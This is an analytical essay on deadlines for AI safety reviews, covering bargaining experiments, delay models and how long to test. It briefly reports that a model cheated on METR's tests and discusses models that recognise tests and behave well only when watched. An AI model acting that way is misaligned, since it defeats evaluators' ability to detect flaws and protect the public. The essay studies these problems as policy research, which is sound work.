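The deadline moved the split toward the proposer by only two or three tokens, not the 23 that the theory predicts. The one-minute limit moved it further than the three-minute limit. Proposers often delayed their final offers until close to the deadline. Under the one-minute limit, 87.5% of agreements came in the last ten seconds, and under the three-minute limit, 75.6% came in the last 20.

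Proposers made their final offer 61 seconds later on average with the three-minute limit than with no limit, so the limit caused much of the delay. If developers and reviewers behave in the same way, a 30-day limit could delay their agreement from day 15 to day 29. This applies only to reviews in which the testing is already finished. It does not apply to METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when the evaluators were waiting for a final version rather than a better offer.

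Gneezy and colleagues mention a related experiment by Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky, in which a proposer could repeat a demand over several rounds of an ordinary ultimatum game. In that game, the proposer makes the final offer even when there is only one round. In theory, extra rounds should not change the split if the sum stays constant, and in the experiment they made little difference. This suggests that a deadline affects the terms mainly when it changes who can make the final offer.

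People also carried out threats that a purely selfish player never would. In the game without a deadline, responders rejected an offer of 13 tokens 128 times, and proposers quit after 25 of those rejections. A responder who turned down 13 in the hope of 14 could therefore expect only about 11. Proposers almost never quit after a responder rejected 12, and never after a responder rejected a lower offer. Developers may likewise refuse a demand they consider unfair, even if accepting it would be more profitable.

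Adding a second responder strengthened the proposer's position more than the deadline did. With a three-minute limit, the average accepted offer fell from 11.48 tokens to 8.45 when there was a second responder, and to 7.07 in the last five games. A developer that can choose among private evaluators is in a similar position to the proposer. An evaluator that demands more testing time or stricter safeguards may lose the work to a less demanding competitor. Anthropic has suggested that the government assign evaluators at random, which would remove the developer's advantage.

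### More failures under time pressure

Another experiment varied the time pressure on bargainers. The players had reference points that a larger budget could have covered but the budget they had to divide could not. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports that first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at every level of pressure. But under more pressure, pairs more often failed to agree and were less likely to choose an equal split. Failures increased more among pairs whose first proposals conflicted more.

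Last-minute agreements were also more common under pressure among pairs that agreed, but the difference disappeared when the researchers included the pairs that failed. Studying reviews only through approved products could mislead in the same way, because it leaves out negotiations that ended without agreement at the deadline.

The rise in failures in the reverse ultimatum game, from 13% to 20 or 22%, is suggestive but not large, and detecting a change of that size may take hundreds of participants. The registration of a more recent experiment, *Bargaining and Deadlines*, describes a plan to use 384 people in 24 groups of 16, a sample estimated to be large enough to detect a change of about eight percentage points in the failure rate. An earlier study in the same laboratory found a failure rate of about 25% in rounds where both players could have gained from a deal.

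In *Time Pressure and Closing of the Mind in Negotiation*, Carsten De Dreu (2003) found that negotiators under high time pressure processed information less thoroughly, relied more on stereotypes, and were slower to drop the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They may therefore miss an agreement that could help both sides. For example, a developer might be willing to restrict access for a month if the reviewer dropped its demand for a permanent filter, but two hurried teams arguing about the filter may never discover this.

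In *Ultimatum Deadlines*, a proposer makes an offer and decides how long the responder has to consider it. The responder chooses a minimum deadline and will accept only if given at least that long. A proposer who is uncertain about the responder's situation should allow more time, unless the uncertainty is very large. In the laboratory experiment, responders' minimums were about right on average, but proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. A developer that sets a launch date without asking its evaluators how long their tests take could make the same mistake.

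### Revealing a private deadline

A developer may have a deadline that the reviewer doesn't know about, such as a launch planned for the week before a rival's. In theory, it has a strong reason not to reveal that deadline. *Bargaining with Deadlines* analyzes computer programs that negotiate for their owners, each with a secret deadline. In the only equilibrium, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the program facing it concedes everything. An earlier offer would suggest that the program making it was close to its deadline, so the other should refuse and keep waiting.

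Experiments with people suggest the opposite. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment that varied the time pressure on negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to an agreement were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their final deadline, even if their alternatives were poor.

Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues that negotiators prefer to keep their deadlines secret because they think about the pressure a deadline puts on them and overlook that it also ends the talks for the other side. Once the other side knows about the deadline, it has a reason to concede sooner. The programs in the theoretical model would concede everything rather than end without a deal, whereas people often refuse a lopsided one,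 which probably explains some of the difference between the programs' results and people's.

Moore wrote a follow-up in 2008 with Francesca Gino. Harvard later found Gino responsible for research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. Her co-authors have since documented the sources of the data in their joint papers, and Moore (2024) wrote a message about the 2008 paper. Moore's earlier work is the safer basis for the claim that revealing a deadline helps.

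Whether a developer should follow this advice depends on the expiry default. Under a release default, the reviewer loses its chance to obtain mitigations once the model is released, so knowing the launch date should make it settle its demands sooner. Under a hold default, the reviewer loses nothing if the launch date passes, so disclosing the date would show that the developer is in a hurry without putting pressure on the reviewer.

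### From $1.25 to a safety review

These experiments differ most obviously from a safety review in their small stakes. A student in the Boston experiment who refused a bad offer gave up about 50 cents. A company that could lose weeks of sales may be less willing to refuse just for the satisfaction of it, which would bring its behavior closer to what the theory predicts. On the other hand, its negotiators have managers and lawyers who can stop them from accepting a deal in the last ten seconds.

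Gneezy and colleagues kept players anonymous and reshuffled the pairs after every game, so nobody could punish a partner who had waited too long the last time. CAISI and OpenAI deal with each other repeatedly, so each could retaliate when the next model comes up for review. This may discourage aggressive last-minute offers, but it also gives both a reason to protect a reputation for toughness.

The experiments differ most from safety review in what happens when time runs out. In the reverse ultimatum game, both players got nothing. Neither a release default nor a hold default treats the parties that equally, and the reviewer doesn't receive a share of the money under either one. The experiments are decent evidence that deadlines delay agreements and help whoever can make the last offer, but they don't test how much more a developer would concede under a hold default. To test that, experimenters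 could give one player most of the sum at expiry in some games and nothing in others.

New experiments could also add a third person who loses money whenever the two players agree on weak terms. In the experiments above, a bad bargain hurts only the people who made it, but in a safety review, two tired negotiators can both be satisfied with a deal on day 29 that leaves the public exposed to a serious attack.

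The players in Gneezy and colleagues' game knew they were bargaining over 25 tokens, and more talking couldn't change that number. A developer and a reviewer may disagree because each knows something about the model that the other doesn't, and a deadline that cuts their bargaining short can also stop them from sharing what they know.

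## Deadlines when the two sides disagree about the facts

If a developer and a reviewer disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can try to share all of it. Sharing won't help if they read the same results differently, as people could with METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were hard to interpret because the model cheated.

Part of the difference may come from their priors, meaning what each side believed before seeing the evidence. Suppose the developer starts a review as if it had already seen the model succeed in one of 20 attempts to break into a network, and the reviewer starts as if it had seen ten successes in 20. The model then makes 20 real attempts and succeeds in three. Even if neither side miscalculates or hides anything, the developer will now estimate the success rate at (1 + 3)/(20 + 20), or 10%, and the reviewer at (10 + 3)/(20 + 20), or 32.5%.

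Each shared attempt brings the two estimates closer together, but by less each time. After *N* shared attempts, the gap is 9/(20 + *N*). It starts at 45 percentage points, falls to 22.5 after 20 attempts, and reaches 5 after 160. The first attempt narrows the gap by about two points, and the 161st by about 0.03.

Each side can learn something from the other's refusal to settle when their disagreement comes from private information. If both sides have the same information and already know each other's views, they learn nothing new from a refusal, and each can only hope that later results will change the other's mind.

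Lawyers show something like this overconfidence. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) cites a survey in which highly experienced American lawyers gave themselves a 63% chance on average of reaching a goal they had set for a case, and 55% reached it. If confidence had reflected better private information, the more confident lawyers should have succeeded more often, but the success rate was about half across most levels of confidence. Lawyers lose little by inflating a survey answer, so this is weaker evidence about negotiators who lose by waiting.

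### Two estimates that add up to 121

*Waiting to Persuade* (Muhamet Yildiz, 2004) explains how disagreement about the facts can delay a deal. In its model, each bargainer expects events to prove him right, so he waits for the other to agree.

Suppose an agreement on releasing a model is worth 100 in total, and its terms divide this between the two sides, with lighter safeguards giving the developer a larger share. The reviewer will finish its next tests on day 20. If the results are clean, the developer will be in a strong position and will get 90. Otherwise, it will get 30.

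The developer puts the chance of a clean result at 95%, so it expects to get 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87. The reviewer puts the chance at 60%, so it expects the developer to get 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 30 = 66, which leaves 34 for the reviewer.

The two sides' expectations add up to 121, but there is only 100 to divide, so they will settle now only if they would lose more than 21 in total by waiting. If each side would lose 13, the developer will accept as little as 74 today and the reviewer as little as 21, so a deal is possible. If each would lose 5, the developer wants at least 82 and the reviewer at least 29, and no division of 100 satisfies both.

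The 21 is the gap between their probabilities (0.35) times the amount that depends on the result (60). A modest disagreement can therefore hold up a deal as long as a huge one if more depends on the test result.

The two sides wait until day 20, losing 5 each, and then have 90 to share. In effect, they have given up 10 to make a bet with each other. This calculation leaves out any value the results have for the public, which may justify the wait even if both sides are waiting for the wrong reason.

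### A deadline before the results and one after them

Suppose the two sides would lose a total of 10 from the delay if they waited until day 20, which is little enough that they would wait if there were no deadline. Suppose also that under a release default, the developer would get 80 by releasing without an agreement, and the reviewer would get nothing.

| Deadline | Under a release default | Under a hold default |
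| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 10, before the results | They settle without the results | They wait until day 20 |
| Day 30, after the results | They settle without the results | They wait until day 20 |

If release is the default on day 10, the test results will come too late to affect the terms. Both sides then agree that without a settlement the developer would get 80 and the reviewer nothing, which leaves room for a deal. But under that deal the developer gets at least 80, while the reviewer gets at most 20 and gives up tests it expected to be worth more.

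Under a hold default, both sides still expect the results on day 20, so the deadline doesn't affect their bet.

Under a release default, the day-30 deadline matters because the developer would no longer accept 30 after a bad result if it could wait ten more days and get 80. If we ignore the small cost of those ten days, the test result now changes what the developer gets by only 10, and the disagreement is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. Waiting for the results costs more than that, so the two sides settle at once. This assumes that the developer would still get 80 after releasing a model that had just failed a test. If lawsuits and lost customers would cut that to 40, the test result would change what the developer gets by 50, the disagreement would be worth 17.5, and both sides would wait for the results.

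Reviewers often don't know when a decisive result will arrive. Vasserman and Yildiz model a lawsuit in which conclusive evidence may arrive on any day before a fixed trial date. Suppose the decisive result in the example has a 5% chance of arriving each day. One more day of waiting then seems worth 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 to the two sides together. They wait if their combined cost is 1 a day, but normally settle if it is 2.

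The trial in Vasserman and Yildiz's model also settles who was right. A comparable rule for AI would send an unresolved dispute to an arbiter on the last day. If the daily cost is 1 and arbitration would cost the two sides 25, they wait until the last day and then settle, because 25 is more than 21. If arbitration would cost only 15, they let the arbiter decide. More disputes therefore go to arbitration when it is cheap.

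Making the loser pay has a similar effect. If the side the tests proved wrong had to pay a testing bill of 20, the amount that depends on the result would rise from 60 to 80, and the two sides would settle today only if waiting cost more than 28. Vasserman and Yildiz predict longer delays and more trials when the loser pays the legal fees. The evidence they cite is mixed. Studies of medical malpractice suits found more trials under this rule, but a comparison of district courts found no significant difference in the lawsuits people pursued.

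The model also supports running the most informative tests early, because negotiators who expect a lot of evidence at once have a reason to hold out until it arrives. A reviewer with a 30-day limit would do better to run its decisive test in the first week than in the fourth.

The two sides could also sign a deal today with terms that depend on the test results. The developer would get the terms worth 90 if the tests are clean and the terms worth 30 if not, and would release the model only to vetted partners in the meantime. Each side gets the bet it wanted without delaying the agreement. In related work on bargaining over risky assets, Yildiz found that immediate agreement is always one possible equilibrium when the parties can choose any efficient way of sharing the risk. Such a deal has a limit in safety that it doesn't have in finance, because stricter terms on day 20 can't undo an attack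 that someone carried out with the model on day 12.

### Why stubborn people may settle sooner

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) showed that greater disagreement between two sides often does not make them take longer to settle. The players in its model disagree about who will get to make later offers, which determines how much each can demand.

In the simplest case, two players divide a dollar that will be worth 60 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each is certain that he will make tomorrow's offer and take all 60 cents, so each wants at least that much today. These demands add up to more than a dollar, so the players wait until tomorrow.

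Suppose the dollar lasts until day 3, losing 40% of its remaining value each day, and each player is certain that he will make every offer still to come. If they reach day 2 without a deal, they will wait for day 3. A player who refuses a deal on day 1 therefore has to wait two days, so he will accept 36% of what the dollar is worth on day 1. Whoever makes the offer that day keeps the other 64%. On day 0, each player expects to be the one who keeps that 64%, which is worth about 38 cents to him now. A dollar is enough to give both players at least that much, so they settle on day 0.

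The players in the longer game are at least as overconfident as those in the shorter one. They settle because each knows the other will still be overconfident tomorrow and will demand a lot then too, so waiting gains them little. Yildiz proved that two players agree immediately if they will remain optimistic for long enough, provided they know each other's beliefs and don't expect to revise them. They must also be optimistic about their shares of a deal with each other. A developer that expects a court to throw out the reviewer's demands may wait for the court, however stubborn the reviewer is.

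A short time limit can therefore cause a delay that a longer one would prevent. Suppose the deal loses 1% of its value each day, and each side is certain that it will make every remaining offer. With 30 days to go, each side expects to get 74% of today's value by waiting until the last day, so they wait. With 100 days to go, each expects only 37% from waiting until the end, and by the reasoning of the four-day example no earlier date is worth waiting for either, so they settle on the first day. Real negotiators would notice if the other side kept making offers, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

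The players in *Waiting to Persuade* learn as they bargain, revising their beliefs by the same formula as the developer and reviewer at the start of this section. This gives each a reason to wait for the other to change their mind. With the same numbers as before, one player expects to make half of the offers, the other expects her to make one in 20, and each holds this view as firmly as if it came from 20 observations. If the deal loses 1% of its value each round, under Yildiz's equations they reach a deal in the sixth round.

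At that point their beliefs are still 36 percentage points apart, compared with 45 at the start. They settle because learning has slowed, so another round is unlikely to change the other side's mind enough to justify the wait. It would take 871 rounds for the gap to become too small to cause any delay. If both sides had started with the same 45-point gap but held their beliefs as firmly as if they came from 200 observations, they would have settled in the first round.

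The developer therefore has good reason to wait for more tests only if the reviewer is open to persuasion. Yildiz also found that very patient players may wait arbitrarily long, although the delay then does them little harm. That result leaves out customers who want the model, and they may be less patient.

### Waiting for bargaining power to shift

In the models above, bargaining power can shift from one round to the next as the side making the next offer changes. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) instead assumes that bargaining power stays the same until some important event. In a safety review, the event could be an election, a major cyberattack, or a rival's release of a similar model. Both sides agree on who is stronger today, but each expects the next event to strengthen its own position.

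A deadline gives the two sides a reason to wait, because whoever is stronger on the last day can largely dictate the terms. Suppose each side expects to have three-quarters of the bargaining power then. If the deal will still be worth more than two-thirds of what it is worth today, each side expects to get more than half of today's value by waiting, so no split today would satisfy both.

Under Simsek and Yildiz's condition for delay, the two sides wait if the daily gain they expect from waiting is larger than the share of the deal lost each day. The expected gain is the daily chance of an event, multiplied by the sides' optimism about it and by the weight bargaining power will have near the deadline. Optimism is the amount by which the shares of power they each expect after an event add up to more than 1. If the daily chance is 2%, optimism is 0.5 and the weight is 0.87, the expected gain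 is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.87, or about 0.9% of the deal per day. The sides then wait if the deal loses 0.2% a day and settle if it loses 1%.

They cite a finding that between 1947 and 1990 the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. This fits their model, but legislators may also avoid deals before an election because they fear how voters will react.

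A vague deadline may not remove this delay. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, found that optimists stop waiting for the deadline if its date is random and they can make offers very frequently. In Simsek and Yildiz's model, however, they still wait for a random deadline if it becomes likely enough to arrive soon, because bargaining power won't have time to change much before then.

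| Model | What the two sides disagree about | They wait if | They settle at once if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yildiz, *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* | Who will make later offers | The last offer is close | They will stay optimistic for long and won't learn |
| Yildiz, *Waiting to Persuade* | The same, but they learn as they go | Beliefs will soon change a lot | Beliefs are firm or waiting is expensive |
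| Simsek and Yildiz | Whom the next event will favor | Power will soon count for much more, and waiting is cheap | Conditions stay the same over time |
| Vasserman and Yildiz | What decisive evidence will show | The belief gap and the stakes outweigh the cost of waiting | The belief gap or the stakes are small |

### Delay that improves the decision

In the models above, waiting costs the two sides money and has no benefit. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2012) studies disputes in which delay can lead to a better choice, because a side with a weak proposal finds it too expensive to keep defending it. The two sides have private information but start from the same prior.

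Suppose the developer wants to release a model with a filter, and the reviewer wants to restrict it to vetted customers. At most one of these options is good, and a good option is worth 10 more to each side than a poor one. Each side also gets a private benefit of 4 if its option is chosen, because it has already done the work for it. Each knows whether its own option is good but can't prove it, and neither can pay the other to give way. Each side loses 0.2 for every day they wait. If neither has conceded when the review period ends, a coin toss decides.

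A side with a good option always holds out. A side with a poor option would rather keep its own if the other side's is also poor and concede if the other's is good, but it has to guess which is true. If the decision is immediate, it concedes when it puts the chance that the other option is also poor below (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. If it starts at 70%, neither side would concede, so an immediate decision would be a coin toss and a good option would lose half the time.

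Time helps because each day without a concession is a sign that the other side may have a good option. In equilibrium, a side with a poor option has some chance of conceding each day, and its estimate of the chance that the other side's option is also poor falls from 70% to 60% in just under six days. After that, the deadline is close enough that both sides hold out. On the last day, the length of the review period determines what a side with a poor option does.

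| Length of the review period | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Under 2.5 days | Nobody concedes, and a coin toss decides |
| 2.5 to 5.8 days | Some early concessions, then deadlock and a coin toss |
| 5.8 to 11.8 days | Some early concessions, then a stall and perhaps a concession on the last day |
| 11.8 days | The same, but a side with a poor option is certain to concede by the last day |
| 11.8 to 24 days | A good option still always wins, but later on average |
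| Over 24 days | The dispute ends before the deadline |

The best review period is therefore about 12 days, the shortest in which a good option always wins. If a poor option is worth nothing, each side can expect 5.1 on average from a 12-day period after the cost of waiting, compared with 4.3 from an immediate coin toss. The general formula for the best length, when it isn't zero, is

*T* = (*b*/*c*) × [*g*/2 + ln((1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*))],

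where *b* is the private benefit, *c* the daily cost, *g* the 60% cutoff and *p* the initial estimate of 70%.

A time limit of this kind is best only when the initial conflict is moderate. If each side with a poor option starts below 60%, it concedes at once and needs no review period. If it starts above about 80% in this example, the talks would take so long that both sides would do better to toss the coin immediately. Between these levels, the best period is longer when the conflict or the private benefit is greater, or when waiting does less harm. Damiano and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Virginia law, which requires couples to separate for a year before a divorce if they are contesting matters such as child custody, and for six months if they are not.

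The result depends on a firm deadline. Damiano and colleagues found that a constant daily chance of the talks breaking down can't achieve this, because no day is clearly the last and the final concession never comes. They also assume the two sides can't extend the period. A developer and a reviewer who both expect an extension on day 12 would have no reason to concede that day.

The coin toss also matters, because a default of release would guarantee the developer its own option if nobody conceded. In the example, this would give a developer with a poor filter more reason to hold out, and every deadlock would end in release even if the restriction was the better option.

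### How many messages it takes to agree

The two sides in Damiano and colleagues' model need days of harmful delay because neither can trust what the other says. A result by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that they should end up with the same estimate if both are honest. In 1976 he proved that two people with the same prior but different evidence must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

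Aumann's proof doesn't show how people come to agree. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied two people who take turns announcing their estimates and revising them. If there are finitely many things each person could have seen, the two reach the same estimate after a finite number of rounds.

Suppose both sides start by giving a model a 50% chance of being dangerous. Each runs its own test, which is right 80% of the time. The developer gets a result of "safe" and announces a 20% chance of danger. The reviewer gets a result of "dangerous" and announces 80%. Each can work out the other's test result from the number announced. The two results cancel out, so both sides return to 50%.

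Agreement takes longer when different evidence could have led to the same estimate. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found cases in which two people repeat their estimates for many rounds and then suddenly agree. Each repetition rules out some evidence that the other person might have seen, even though the estimates don't change. Two weeks without visible progress therefore don't prove that a discussion is useless.

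The two sides can also agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose a filter works only if its version matches the model's. The developer knows which of two versions of the model it will ship, the reviewer knows which of two versions of the filter it has tested, and each thinks the other's version is equally likely to be either one. Both announce a 50% chance that the filter works, so they agree immediately. If they exchanged version numbers, they would know for certain whether it works. A reviewer with little time should therefore ask for the evidence behind an estimate before discussing the estimate.

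The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two people with a common prior need to exchange at most on the order of 1/*e*² bits to agree to within *e* with high probability, however much evidence each of them has. Ignoring a constant factor, that is 100 bits to agree to within ten percentage points and 10,000 to agree to within one.

Thirty days is plenty of time to send 10,000 bits, which is less than two pages of text. The hard part is working out what each message implies. An ideal reasoner would consider everything the other side might have seen and how the other side would then have responded to each earlier message. Aaronson also gave a procedure for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/*e*⁶. For an accuracy of ten points, that exponent is about a million, so nobody could carry out the procedure.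 The bound therefore shows that the number of messages doesn't have to make honest talk slow, but a legislator can't use it to work out how many days experts need to understand each other.

### When the two sides don't share a prior

All three agreement results assume a common prior, meaning the two people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Without it, they can announce their estimates forever and still disagree. The developer at 10% and the reviewer at 32.5% have already seen the same 20 attempts, so neither can learn of new evidence from the other's estimate.

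The assumption about priors also determines whether the 121 example can arise between honest people. With a common prior, hearing each other's estimates would move the developer down from 95% and the reviewer up from 60%, unless one of them had much better evidence. If they met at 80%, the developer would expect 78 and the reviewer 22, for a total of 100, so even a small loss from waiting would make them settle today. With different priors, the total stays at 121 however long they talk.

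Economists disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann and others defend the common prior partly because it lets economists trace every disagreement to a difference in information. Critics reply that nothing in the theory of rational choice requires two people to start from the same beliefs. Yildiz argues that even experts who have lived in the same world may never agree on everything, because a lifetime of experience covers so many different things, but that they can converge on a narrow question once both watch the same data. A reviewer who has spent 20 years investigating cyberattacks and a developer who has spent 10 building useful software could easily start a review with very different beliefs.

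The two sides could check whether they disagree because they have seen different evidence. Each would write down its estimate of a risk, show the other all its evidence, and then estimate the risk again. If the gap shrinks, they were missing each other's information, and more time for discussion will probably help. If the gap barely changes, they should spend the remaining days on a test that both accept in advance as decisive, or agree on terms that depend on the test's result.

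Both sides have a reason to overstate their confidence when they write down their forecasts. In Yildiz's models, a player gets a better deal by being more optimistic, as long as the other side believes the optimism is sincere, so a developer that privately thinks 80% may write 95%. Comparing forecasts with results would discourage this. A single review may include dozens of tests, and a developer that gave 20 of them a 95% chance of a clean result would find it hard to claim 95% again if only 12 came back clean.

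## How long a reviewer should keep testing

We can judge a time limit against the choice of a hypothetical person who alone decides when to release a model, and who bears both the losses from waiting and the harm if the model is dangerous. This person has nobody to bargain with or persuade, and only has to decide each week whether another week of tests is worth the delay. A time limit does harm if it ends the tests sooner than they would.

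### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A reviewer can decide in advance how long to test, or use a stopping rule and test until the evidence reaches a set strength, however long that takes. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such rules in the 1940s. His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan in which an investigator first chooses how much risk of each wrong decision to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide between two actions.

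For example, a reviewer might accept a model that breaks into a practice network in 5% of attempts but not one that does so in 20%, and tolerate a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other. The reviewer tracks how much likelier the results so far would be at the 20% rate than at the 5% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each break-in multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The reviewer objects if the ratio reaches 19 and clears the model if it falls to 1/19. The reviewer would therefore object if the first three attempts all succeeded, or clear the model if the first 18 all failed.

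A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 50 to keep both risks within 5%. Wald's test needs roughly 30 on average if the true rate is 5%, and fewer if it is 20%. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* calls this saving in the average number of observations considerable. But a single review can take much longer. If the true rate is about 11%, the ratio doesn't tend to rise or fall, and the reviewer may still be undecided after 50 attempts.

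AI evaluators have started to use stopping rules. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents optstop, a software package published on a UK government GitHub account. It can end an evaluation once it has narrowed a model's score to within a set margin, such as 2.5 percentage points either way, or once more data barely narrows the range. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists other rules, such as stopping when the score is confidently above or below a threshold. The paper's statistical guarantees hold even if the user stops for some other reason. Many standard tests lack this property, so people who keep checking the results and stop when they like them get too many false findings.

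These rules mainly save computing time. To decide how many weeks to test a model before release, a reviewer also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do and how much is lost with each week of waiting.

### Five weeks or eight

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss of 100, and each week of delay causes a loss of 0.5. If the flaw exists, each week's tests have a 40% chance of finding it, and the developer then fixes it with no further loss. The tests never raise a false alarm.

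After *n* clean weeks, the chance of a flaw is

*p* = (0.1 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.9).

If *p* is the probability that a flaw exists, another week of tests finds one with probability 0.4*p* and prevents expected harm of 40*p*. The delay is worthwhile if 40*p* is more than 0.5, so *p* must be above 1.25%. If the tests find an existing flaw with probability only 0.1, another week prevents expected harm of 10*p*, and *p* must be above 5%.

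| Clean weeks so far | Chance of a flaw, better tests (0.4) | Harm another week would prevent | Chance of a flaw, weaker tests (0.1) | Harm another week would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 4.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.54 | 8.3% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.34 | 6.2% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.12 | 5.05% | 0.505 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.07 | 4.6% | 0.46 |

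With the better tests, a fifth week is still worthwhile but a sixth is not, so the reviewer should stop after five clean weeks. With the weaker tests, the reviewer should stop after eight, although the chance of a flaw is still 4.6%. In both cases, the reviewer stops because more testing would find too little to justify the delay, even though the model may still be unsafe.

A two-week limit raises the total expected loss with both the better and the weaker tests. With the better tests and a review of up to five weeks, the loss from delay averages 2.37 and the expected harm is 0.78, for a total of 3.14. Under the two-week limit, the loss from delay falls to 0.98 but the expected harm rises to 3.60, for a total of 4.58, which is 1.44 more per model. With the weaker tests, the limit raises the total from 8.19 to 9.10, an increase of 0.91.

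A reviewer using the weaker tests loses less from the limit, even though it gives up six weeks of testing instead of three, because it would have found little in those weeks. A reviewer that must finish in two weeks would gain 4.5 by switching from the weaker tests to the better ones, about five times what it would gain by keeping the weaker tests and having unlimited time.

The best length of testing also depends on the stakes. If releasing a flawed model would cost 1,000, the reviewer should test for nine weeks with the better tests and 30 weeks with the weaker ones. The two-week limit would then cost about 32 per model with the better tests.

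### Tests that miss the same flaw every week

The example assumes that each week's tests have a fresh chance of finding the flaw. In practice, a team that missed a flaw in the first week may miss it in the second for the same reason. Suppose half of all flaws are detectable, each with probability 0.8 a week, and the tests can never find the other half. The tests still find 40% of flaws in the first week. But after two clean weeks, a detectable flaw is nearly ruled out, and a third week would prevent harm of only 0.17. The reviewer should stop after the second week, even though the chance of a flaw is still 5.5%.

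A reviewer who didn't know about this blind spot would test for five weeks and report a 0.9% chance of a flaw, when the true figure was 5.3%. Three more weeks of the same tests would make the reviewer more confident without making the model much safer. A different kind of test or restricting the model to vetted customers could help.

Some flaws are so rare that almost any series of tests will miss them. A model that does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 attempts without a failure, and a 5% chance of passing 3,000. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight sets of safety tests against this kind of limit and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic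 ones. The calculation treats the attempts as roughly independent, and repeated versions of the same prompt would provide even less evidence.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If a flawed model recognized the tests in three weeks out of four and behaved well in those weeks, the weekly chance of finding the flaw would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the best review would last eight weeks instead of five. If it recognized every test and behaved well, flawed and safe models would be equally likely to pass each week, so no amount of testing would change the estimate. Kaur argues that a test's value depends on how well it distinguishes a flawed model from a safe one.

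False alarms also complicate the decision. If a safe model set off a false alarm in 5% of weeks, an alarm in the first week would mean only a 47% chance of a real flaw. The reviewer would have to investigate, but if the time limit expired the next day, they would have to decide while the odds of a flaw were still close to even.

### Giving up the option to wait

Suppose a release is worth 15 before counting any harm, and the model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 100 in harm. Releasing at once is worth 15 − 10 = 5, which passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But testing for up to five weeks first is worth 15 − 3.14, or about 11.9. A reviewer that approves the model on the first day therefore gives up the option to wait, which is worth nearly 7.

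Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modeled drug approval by treating the agency's option to wait for more information like a financial option. In his model, a rational agency waits to approve a product until the expected benefit exceeds the danger and also exceeds the value of more information, which shrinks as the agency learns. Very quick approvals are therefore rare, and some products are never approved even if the agency never formally rejects any.

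The agency also approves products sooner, on average, when it knows the company well, because it starts with less uncertainty. In Carpenter's model, a company with many past submissions and a somewhat below-average safety record can still get a faster approval than a newcomer. If AI reviewers behaved this way, OpenAI would get quicker reviews than a new developer, and this alone wouldn't show that OpenAI had captured the reviewer. A uniform 30-day limit would be more likely to end the new developer's review too early than OpenAI's.

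The option to wait is worth less if the developer can undo the release. If it could withdraw a flawed model soon enough to limit the harm to 25, the reviewer should stop after two clean weeks, so a two-week limit would do no damage. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers it controlled, but a developer that lets people download a model can't retrieve the copies.

Even when a product can be recalled, the reviewer may treat approval as final. Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, point out that revisiting a decision can publicize a serious mistake. An agency that worries about its reputation may therefore test longer than the public interest requires.

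### A reward for finishing on time

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, added a deadline to this kind of model. The agency receives a bonus if it approves a product by a certain date, so it accepts weaker evidence until then. Once the date passes, its standard jumps back up. Approvals come sooner on average, but none come immediately after the deadline. The agency also approves more products it should have held back.

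In the weekly example, a small bonus would end the tests early. After three clean weeks, the remaining tests are worth about 0.5 more than they cost. A reviewer offered a bonus of 0.6 for clearing the model by the end of the third week would stop there, with the chance of a flaw at 2.3% instead of 0.9%.

Carpenter and Grimmer find that moving the deadline back can increase wrongful approvals if the bonus stays the same, because the agency accepts weaker evidence for longer. Decisions can also become less predictable, because some products get through just before the deadline and the rest wait much longer. In one set of simulations, wrongful approvals barely changed at low bonuses and then rose sharply over a narrow range of higher ones, so a legislature that tried a small penalty for lateness could learn little about the effect of a larger one.

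Carpenter and Grimmer leave open whether deadlines do more harm than good, since earlier access to good products may outweigh the extra mistakes. Their result also depends on a bonus that the agency earns only by approving. If a written objection also counted as meeting the deadline, a reviewer in doubt could object instead of lowering its standard. That would prevent some dangerous releases but hold back more models that are safe.

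### When the developer pays for the tests

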